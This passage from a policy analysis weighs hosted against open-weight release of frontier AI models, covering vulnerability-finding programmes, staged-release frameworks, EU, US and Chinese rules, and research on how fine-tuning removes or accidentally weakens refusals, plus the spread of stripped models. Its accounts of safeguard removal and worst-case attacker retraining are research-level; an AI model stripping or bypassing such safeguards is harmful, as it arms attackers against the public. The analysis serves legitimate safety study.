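Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are better documented. By 2 November, it had reported 37,966 findings and published 7,349 of them, but had marked only 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The number marked as fixed had risen by 15 since early September. After Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrew mistakes, 5,276 of the published findings remained, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so it had marked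 about 4% of them as fixed.

People have to check what the model finds, and they can't keep up. By October, Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by hand. It has begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports and analysed 34. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

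These figures probably understate the benefit. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and companies can repair their own code faster than volunteers can. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, though they were using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic, but Todd reports that they exploit AI-discovered flaws at about the same rate as other flaws, so the low count is not good evidence that the head start worked.

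The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders check. If he is right, restricting Mythos did less to keep bug-finding tools from attackers. Anthropic agrees that public models can find many flaws, but says Mythos Preview was better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks. The case for restricting the model therefore rests more on its skill at attacking than at finding bugs.

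The head start that hosting gives defenders would help less in biology than in software. A software company can patch a flaw in weeks, but a few months would rarely be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Hosting a model with dangerous biological skills would have to prevent misuse for years, and that protection would end once another developer released the weights of an equally capable model.

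### Self-interest and regulatory capture

Anthropic and OpenAI profit from selling access to models that nobody else can offer. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that selective access lets them sell hacking tools while keeping them from attackers. Anthropic would also gain directly from action on distillation. TNW's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using 25,000 fake accounts to hold 29 million exchanges with Claude. But Anthropic does not charge extra for the restricted version of its current model. Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* both start at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

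Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to keep out competitors. Mandatory testing could have this effect even if the same rule covered open and closed models. A hosted model could pass with its filters running, but an open model would have to be safe without its safeguards, because testers would have to assume that users will remove them. This stricter standard reflects a real difference in risk, but it means a low threshold for testing would hurt open developers most. Exempting less capable models would protect startups and universities only if regulators set the threshold high enough.

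Anthropic has also supported strict rules for itself. According to Axios, the company endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI backed a version without those requirements. Anthropic's choice is some evidence that it wants more than protection from competitors, although a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one. An independent body like the one Toh and Jain propose could set the threshold with less of a conflict of interest.

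### Small defenders and dependence on a few companies

Glasswing began with some of the world's largest technology companies, and other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Early confidentiality terms also limited what partners could tell outsiders about the flaws they found, until Anthropic relaxed the terms in May (ITPro, *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*). Starting with large companies made some sense, because one fix in a common operating system protects millions of people. But a small utility company may run specialised software that none of these large companies checks.

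Both developers have since made access easier. Small utilities, regional hospitals and individual researchers can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within days. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. These programmes still have to grow a great deal. In June, when Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A talented newcomer with no record of reporting flaws may also struggle to qualify, whereas anyone can download an open model.

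Vetted users also depend on the provider and its government, as when Anthropic's customers lost access in June 2026. Toh and Jain admit that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and would limit this by keeping the exploration tier broad and giving vetted researchers and auditors access to the top tier. Under MAIAM, regulators would decide who gets access instead of developers, but most users would still rely on a few companies' servers. Defenders can protect themselves by keeping an open-weight model to fall back on, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. But if developers kept all the most powerful models hosted, the fallback would be less capable than the model it replaced.

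## The case for staged release decided model by model

A developer can also decide separately for each model. It tests the model, publishes the weights if they would add little danger, and otherwise hosts the model and reassesses it later. Toh and Jain would never let the public download a model in their top tier, but supporters of staged release think that a model too dangerous to publish today may be safe enough in a year, once defenders have prepared for it. Staged release depends on tests that predict misuse and on developers who are willing to withhold weights.

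### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, published a detailed version of the approach, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) start from an earlier set of safety procedures, which Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab, and look for those, such as identity checks and request filters, that stop working when a developer gives up control of a model. The framework covers only open models near the frontier, so it would put no new burden on the makers of most models.

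Developers who follow it would judge a release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** is where and how people use the model. A host can set the same rules for all its customers, but a downloaded model may end up in a hospital or a hobbyist's bedroom with nobody monitoring it.
- **Threat source** is whoever or whatever could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults in the model itself.
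- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without added safeguards, especially any skill that a harmful plan could not succeed without.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand harm and recover from it. Patched software and checks on orders for synthetic DNA both raise it.

Environment, threat and capability together determine how much danger a release creates. The release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh these factors together, without a formula. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, one high rating is enough to restrict a model, whereas under Tse and colleagues' approach, strong defences can offset a dangerous capability. That approach would let developers publish more models, but two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

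Resilience is also hard to use as a criterion for releasing open weights. Tse and colleagues say that the same model could be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another, but published weights reach every country at once. A developer that considers only well-defended countries will underestimate the danger to the rest.

### Why open weights cross the threshold sooner

Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model becomes too dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Testers can judge a hosted model with its safeguards in place, but they have to judge an open-weight model by the most a skilled team could make it do after retraining.

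The framework describes four kinds of user. Ordinary users rely on jailbreaks that others have published, skilled developers can train adapters on a single machine, professional teams can retrain the whole model, and a few well-resourced groups have as much expertise and computing power as a model developer. A host can try to exclude some of these users, but all of them can download open weights. Most criminals lack the hardware to retrain the largest models, but once one team removes a model's refusals and posts the result, everyone else can use it.

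Testers therefore need to say which attackers they mean, but Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that they often don't. Zhang proposes describing attackers by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A finding that a model gives "little help" might hold for a novice with a weekend but not for a funded group with a year.

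A developer that lowers the threshold should avoid counting the loss of refusals twice. If testers have already removed the refusals, their results include that effect. A lower threshold can still make up for the loss of monitoring and bans, which no test of the model measures.

### One model in three zones

Suppose a company has trained a coding model called Heron. Testers have it attempt 100 simulated attacks on a company network, and it completes four with its safeguards on. They then retrain it to stop refusing and run the attacks again. The best open-weight model already available completes 30 after the same retraining. The table shows how three possible results for the retrained Heron might fit the framework's zones. The figures and the example of a red line (an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable) are invented.

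| Zone | Heron's result without refusals | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Green: broadly acceptable | 31 of 100 | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow: tolerable with safeguards | 55 of 100 | Hosts Heron or gives the weights only to approved users, then tests again |
| Red: unacceptable | Crosses a red line, for example by shutting down a simulated power grid without human help | Suspends the release |

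With a score of 31, publishing Heron would give attackers almost nothing new. With a score of 55, it would give them a much better tool than any they can already download, and many hospitals and utilities would not be ready for it. The company could accept a score of 55 if it hosted Heron, because most customers would use the safeguarded version, which completes four attacks, and the company could ban those who got round the safeguards. Publishing the weights would remove both protections. The yellow zone therefore matters most for open models, because a host can still release a yellow-zone model to the public with safeguards, while an open developer has to hold back the unrestricted download.

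The company could first give vetted security teams access to Heron so they can find flaws, and then open the API to everyone. Z.ai followed a similar order with GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. Suppose that after nine months most hospitals have patched the flaws and a rival's open model completes 50 attacks. Heron is as capable as before, but society is more resilient and its release would add less to what attackers can already do. A new test could put it in the green zone.

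Someone could also find a retraining method that took a published Heron across the red line. The company could then no longer suspend the release, and would have to rely on download sites to remove copies and on defenders to prepare. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the relevant tests whenever they change a model's training data, design or tools, so that no one relies on an old result for a changed model.

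The depth of testing would depend on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpassed them would need the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simplified checks. This would keep costs down for small developers, but the comparison is a poor guide to danger if the closed models are dangerous too.

### How the stages would work

Thinking Machines, the US company led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, proposed a similar path in July 2026. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends that developers choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step, and gives each stage a purpose:

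1. Defenders get early access through an API, so they can find and patch weaknesses.
2. Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the company's servers, for example to build filters that detect attacks.
3. Vetted safety researchers can examine its internal workings.
4. The public gets monitored access, which shows the company how people try to misuse the model.
5. The company publishes the weights, if the evidence supports it.

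The company says the stages are "not a fixed sequence" and need not end with publication. It also says defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but each new group with access adds people who might misuse it. Expanding access slowly limits misuse, but if the company moves too slowly, defenders will be preparing for a model that others have overtaken.

The company's own first model, Inkling, was an easier case because it was below the frontier. Four outside organisations tested it for general misuse, risks to vulnerable users, weapons and hacking, and attempts to escape control. The company also tested a version without refusals. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Inkling's weights were available at launch, but the company held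 back those of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing. Inkling therefore shows how a developer might clear a model for release, but not how the company would handle one like Heron at 55.

Thinking Machines has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or what would make it stop, though it plans to publish more detail. It also sells the hosted fine-tuning service Tinker, so it would profit if other developers adopted hosted fine-tuning as a stage. This financial interest doesn't make the stage less useful, but it is another reason for someone else to set the criteria.

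In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, define the thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. A developer would have to make a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough for a given kind of release. International standards bodies could eventually take over from the institutes, but they work too slowly to do this at first.

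For models that are too dangerous to publish but valuable to science, Özcan and colleagues suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive records. Researchers would have much more freedom than through an API, but a single leak would have the same effect as publication. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. Sandboxes are safer because researchers work with the model on a controlled system without receiving the files. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may never be safe to open.

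### Missing and inconclusive tests

Few developers report doing the testing that a model-by-model approach requires. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) set out evaluation practices suited to open weights and checked 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four of them. Only one family met all four, and most met none. Developers may have run tests that they didn't publish, but outsiders cannot rely on those.

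OpenAI was more careful than most with gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company tested the model by retraining it for harmful tasks, and gave more weight than in earlier releases to comparisons with existing models. But no outside body oversaw the decision, and even the most careful developer can delay a dangerous capability only until a less careful one publishes it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

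Nobody could test every modified copy either. Public sites host millions of models, many adapted from a small number of originals, according to Toh and Jain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that tests involving retraining need a lot of computing power, which makes them hard to run on thousands of models. Testers can make the job manageable by focusing on the originals and asking what the worst copy could do, but they would still miss copies made with methods invented later.

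Even good tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because a failed attempt may only mean that the testers missed something. Zhang illustrates this limit with testimony by the machine learning professor David Krueger to Canada's parliament. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, it could not confidently rule out that the model might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. A host can take such a risk and act if trouble appears. For open weights, the decision to release depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that has to show that a powerful model is safe may never be able to publish it, but if critics have to show that the model is dangerous, some dangerous models will be released.

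### European law

The EU's AI Act uses computing power as a rough guide to danger. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the rules generally cover a model trained with more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) if it can produce text, audio, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the EU may classify a model as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties.

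Open-source developers get a partial exemption. According to the Commission's guidelines, as reproduced by PPC Land (2025), they need not keep technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models. The exemption requires a free and open-source licence, so a downloadable model whose licence forbids some uses may not qualify. It also excludes models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of such models, open or closed, must notify the Commission and take steps to make them safe and secure.

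The Act therefore treats the most powerful open and hosted models similarly, whereas Tse and colleagues would set a lower limit for open ones. Computing power is also becoming a less reliable guide to how dangerous a model is. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, so a future model could be dangerous and still fall below 10²⁵ operations.

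People who modify a model in ways that significantly change its abilities or systemic risk can also take on a developer's duties. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing refusals takes far less. Retraining a model with 100 billion active weights on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, by a common estimate of six operations per weight for each token. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵, more than a million times as much. The Commission could still argue that removing the refusals had changed the systemic risk, but it would first have to identify who removed them.

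Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers give large developers a strong reason to test before release. But while the Commission can cut European customers off from a hosted model, it can't remove copies of an open model from their computers. For this reason, the *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* from the Centre for Future Generations, where Özcan and colleagues work, warns the EU against simply applying its policies on open-source software to open weights.

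### US policy and the reach of export controls

For years the US government has considered restricting open weights without deciding when it would do so. In 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, warned that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot withdraw access. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, but not restrict open weights yet. Zhang points out that American and British agencies have named limits on release among the strongest available safeguards, but have no clear procedure for using them.

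In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public. The Trump administration abandoned it that May.

In June 2026, export controls took Anthropic's models offline. The controls required a licence to give any foreign person access, even inside the United States, and Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The controls could not have cut off access to a model that people had already downloaded.

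Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right points, such as the supply of chips. Chatham House finds that chip controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power but have not stopped DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive open models. Governments could also control weights before a company publishes them. But another article in Just Security argues that a licence requirement would end open access by forcing developers to check who was downloading a model, and would do little about misuse at home.

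Companies that run open models for others may be easier to regulate. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, recommends focusing on firms that provide access. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift from developers to download sites and hosts. Regulating hosts would miss people who run models on their own machines, but it would cover more use of the largest models, because few people have the terabyte or more of memory needed to run one.

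In 2026 several writers proposed testing instead of bans. Just Security's August article on Chinese models argues that these models should face the same mandatory safety tests as any other. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt open models from rules that reduce risk. Amodei holds much the same view, as do Özcan and colleagues, which suggests that people who disagree about openness could agree on testing. However, a US law requiring a licence to publish weights might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

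### Chinese guidance

China's approach matters especially because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to the dangers of advanced models.

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has since addressed open models more directly. In the September 2026 version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, cited by Tse and colleagues, it asks model developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and their own security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and they concern how developers should publish models more than whether they should. Tse and colleagues also report that people who upload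 modified models do not reliably keep the original's restrictions.

### Delay before an irreversible step

Critics can object that staging only delays when a developer loses control. If the company publishes Heron after nine months, attackers get the same files they would have had on the first day, and nobody can recall them.

As with Glasswing's head start, the delay helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws, and the public record of fixes is poor. A company should therefore base its next step on how many important systems are safe, not on how long it has waited. Moonshot allowed twelve days between hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro and its deadline for publishing the weights, less than the average time taken to patch Glasswing's serious flaws.

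Staging can also lead a company to cancel a release, if it is prepared to change its plans. The hosted stages show it what people try to do with the model. This evidence has gaps, because somebody planning a serious attack may avoid a service that keeps records and wait for the download. Months without apparent misuse on the API are therefore no substitute for testing a version of the model with its refusals removed. A company that has promised customers the weights by a certain date will find it harder to act on bad results.

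### Small increases that add up

Another problem with comparing each release with the models already available is that small increases add up. Suppose a developer may publish any model that completes at most three more attacks out of 100 than the best open model, which starts at 30. After nine releases that each add three, the best open model completes 57, more than the 55 that put Heron in the yellow zone. Every developer followed the rule, but it would have barred any of them from going from 30 to 57 in one release.

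The increases do less harm if they come slowly enough for defenders to keep up. Tse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask developers to periodically review whether the overall trend should change their release threshold. Developers could also compare each model with a fixed starting point, such as the open models of two years earlier, so that the permitted level doesn't rise with every release.

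Red lines would set a firmer limit, because a model that crosses one is unacceptable even if it is only slightly more dangerous than the model before it. But they conflict with the idea that a release adds little risk if similar models are already public. Once one developer has released a model that crosses a red line, a second can argue that withholding its own would protect nobody, and it may be right. A limit on total risk therefore has to bind developers before any of them reaches it. The EU could impose such a limit on every model offered in its market, but a developer elsewhere could still publish the weights of a model that exceeds it.

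## What happens to safeguards when users can retrain a model

Supporters of all three approaches accept that users can remove an open model's refusals. Experiments since 2023 help explain why this is easy, and show that customers with harmless aims can accidentally weaken refusals when they retrain a model. The added danger depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing.

### Why refusals are easy to undo

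A language model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, from an enormous amount of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It changes whether the model answers a harmful request but leaves most of its knowledge intact, because the model needs much of the same knowledge for ordinary work. For instance, a model needs some toxicology to warn a farmer about a pesticide, and it keeps that knowledge after it learns to refuse requests for help with poisoning someone.

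Someone can undo a model's refusals by changing how it responds, without teaching it any toxicology. This takes far less training than building the model did. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, summarises research suggesting that safe behaviour depends on a small part of what the weights encode, and that training for other tasks can overwrite that part.

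### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much refusals limit the dangerous capability that users can get from a model. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, before and after removing their safeguards. They call the difference in usable dangerous capability the safety gap.

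The most direct test would put realistic harmful requests to a model and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself help attackers. They measured two simpler things instead:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous subjects in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are mostly harmless in themselves. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model rated most probable, so a refusal could not hide what it knew.
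- **Compliance** is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The biology set has 283 requests, and a second AI model judged the answers.

Multiplying the two gives a score for usable dangerous capability:

score = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them. The table works through two invented models that refuse equally often.

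| | Accuracy | Compliance with safeguards | Compliance without | Score with safeguards | Score without | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60% | 4% | 90% | 0.024 | 0.540 | 0.516 |
| Large model | 85% | 4% | 90% | 0.034 | 0.765 | 0.731 |

The two models look almost equally safe with safeguards on, but the large model scores much higher without them because it contains more knowledge, so its safety gap is about 40% wider.

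The real models followed a similar pattern. Among the Llama models, accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, while some of those without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The gap in dangerous capability between the two versions therefore widened with size, as it did for Qwen2.5. A developer who tested only the released versions would have missed most of the growth in dangerous capability, because refusals kept the larger models' scores low.

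Removing a model's safeguards can also make it worse at harmless tasks. One method lowered models' scores on trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Another method caused almost no loss, so developers cannot assume that a model will be less capable without its safeguards.

The scores are better for comparing models than for estimating real danger. A model with no knowledge that answered every request would still score about 0.25, because it would guess correctly among four options a quarter of the time. The method also assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on harmless exam questions, which may overstate what the model can do. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, both from 2024 and neither designed to resist retraining.

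### Refusals that weaken by accident

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two chat models on popular collections of everyday instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. After training on one of the collections, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model.

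Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may partly lose its earlier safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be helpful may work against training it to refuse. Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to the training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, but 1,000 examples worked no better, and the rate never returned to its level before fine-tuning.

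Newer models have the same problem, though it depends on the training data. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of seven chat models fine-tuned with small adapters. Training on one general collection of instructions weakened refusals in all 21 runs, typically raising compliance with harmful requests by 22 percentage points. Training for narrow tasks usually changed compliance by only a few points, but training on school maths problems, a harmless subject, raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model. Retraining whole models did more damage than training adapters.

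Compliance also varied when the researchers repeated a training run with only the random starting conditions changed, typically by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. They could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones from the fine-tuned models' internal calculations. This suggests that fine-tuning mainly disrupts the step from detecting a harmful request to refusing it.

For the clinic that trains an adapter on its Swahili conversations, these results make the original model's safety record a poor guide to the safety of the retrained version. The clinic needs to test refusals again after every training run, in Swahili as well as English. Checking whether the assistant still does its job will not reveal weakened refusals. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless training raised the share of harmful requests that the speech model Kimi-Audio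 complied with by 53 percentage points on one test, while its accuracy on a reasoning test fell by only 5 points. One safety test may not be enough either, because *SafeTune* cites evidence that related models can do well on one safety test and badly on another.

Training a model to reason through problems before answering may carry a similar risk. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that two small reasoning models gave unsafe answers to between 54% and 58% of harmful requests, compared with 6% to 22% for ordinary small chat models. Because the comparison was between different models, reasoning training may not explain the whole difference.

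It is unclear who would be responsible if a weakened model harmed someone. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app and trusts the original safeguards. If the app then gives pupils harmful material, the company's changes may break the legal link to the original developer, and Qi and colleagues doubted in 2023 that existing law would hold anyone liable. Hosted fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, as the GPT-3.5 Turbo result shows, but the provider can check for it.

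### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes pre-release tests of whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach the company's "High" danger level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The company also tested whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

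*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a similar model from scratch. They first trained the model to refuse almost nothing, and found they could do this without reducing its general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

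| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Eight tests of biological knowledge and laboratory problem-solving, four of them run with the non-profit SecureBio | Hacking-competition puzzles and five simulated networks |
| Compared with | OpenAI's o3 without refusals, open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and human experts where scores existed | o3 |
| Result | About level with o3 on SecureBio's tests and behind it on three of the other four. Usually level with or slightly ahead of the open models | Behind o3. No model completed a simulated network attack without hints |

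In biology, the retrained model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused, but it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In cybersecurity, the original model had never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals made no difference, and the extra training produced only a slight gain that could have been chance. Most of the model's failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early, which have little to do with hacking. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching code in private, but doing so on a live system would risk being noticed.

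OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to publish. These findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The tests give a reasonable estimate of what a well-funded team could have done with these methods in 2025, but not an upper limit. The researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and someone with better data and tools might make the model more capable. An attacker might also restore some of the biology material that OpenAI left out of the original training. The tests could not show whether a person would succeed in making a weapon, because most of them used harmless questions to measure individual skills.

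The comparison with other open models has the opposite weakness because OpenAI did not retrain those models. It therefore probably underestimated how dangerous they already were, and may have overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. The results also became dated quickly. In 2025, o3 was a sensible benchmark because OpenAI judged it to be below High, but open models have since improved a great deal.

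### The spread of stripped models

Thousands of models stripped of their refusals are available to download. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had compressed and reposted them 8,164 times, mostly in forms that run more easily on ordinary computers.

Other counts differ because researchers search in different ways and don't always separate originals from copies. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 stripped models, averaging more than 15,000 downloads each. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) put the number at about 7,000. Unlike these totals, 10a Labs' monthly counts can show a trend. People published about 89 original stripped models a month until late 2025, when somebody released a program that automated most of the work.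 Over the following months, the rate rose to about 338 a month.

These numbers are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. About 41% of the models and copies that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion weights, and Dombrowski and colleagues' results suggest that models this small contain less dangerous knowledge. Some stripped models also keep part of their safety training. An earlier study that 10a Labs cites found that stripped models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

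Small models are still capable enough for some serious crimes. Casper reports that offenders prefer open models for making sexual abuse images of children because the models run offline and nobody can moderate what they produce. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended language models stripped of their safeguards. It classed a quarter as openly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. The rest could have had lawful uses, and general chatbots were the most common type overall. These shares are rough because an AI model did the sorting and no person checked its accuracy.

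Copying makes models stripped of their safeguards hard to remove. One account with 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but other copies of those models remained available.

### Licences and hosting platforms

Developers can forbid harmful uses in a licence, but most popular models don't come with such terms. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 61.4% of 500 leading models used permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, that don't restrict use. About a fifth came with rules on acceptable use. Google's earlier Gemma models were among these, but *One Offset, Many Models* (2026) lists a Gemma 4 model under Apache 2.0.

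Where licence restrictions exist, they often disappear as people adapt a model. One person might fine-tune a Llama model, another merge the result with a different model, and a third compress it. Each new version inherits the model's abilities automatically, but the licence terms stay visible only if each person copies them onto the new version's page. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often this happens, using records of more than 2.1 million models on Hugging Face. They traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 models with ethical restrictions.

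The share of descendants that still showed the restrictions halved about every 1.3 steps. At that rate, roughly a third would show them after two steps and an eighth after four. By the seventh step, only 9% of models had public records good enough to determine which terms applied. The restrictions may still be legally binding, but a company that downloads such a model can't easily find out about them.

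A model's licence label is sometimes wrong or missing. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) describes models based on Llama 3 that their publishers had relabelled as Apache 2.0. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) describes a case in which 314 of 321 applications had dropped the kind of licence that bans uses such as surveillance.

Hugging Face could require better labels. Xu and colleagues simulated a rule that gave models with no licence information their parent's terms. Applying this rule to fewer than half of these models did not change the seven-step limit, partly because many model families had no usable licence information at any stage. A stricter rule would require every publisher to declare a licence and would treat a model as restricted if its ancestors had none. Applying that rule to three-quarters of the unlabelled models extended the limit to about 20 steps on average, though the results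 varied widely.

Better labels would help honest companies comply, and could give platforms a reason to act against dishonest ones. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the Chinese leader Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited the licence of one of the model's components, which ruled out political uses. This argument would not have worked if every component had a permissive licence, so the platform also needs its own rules. Qi and colleagues suggest that licences could require anyone who fine-tunes a model to pass safety checks before publishing it, but accept that this would be hard to enforce.

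Platforms can also warn users or limit who sees a model. In 2025, Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the stripped models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* as not suitable for all audiences. More than a thousand accounts had published originals, but only three were responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face might therefore achieve more by acting against those three accounts than by pursuing the original publishers one by one. But this would also affect people who use stripped models for legitimate security work, and other sites could still host the files.

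## Whether protections can be built into the weights

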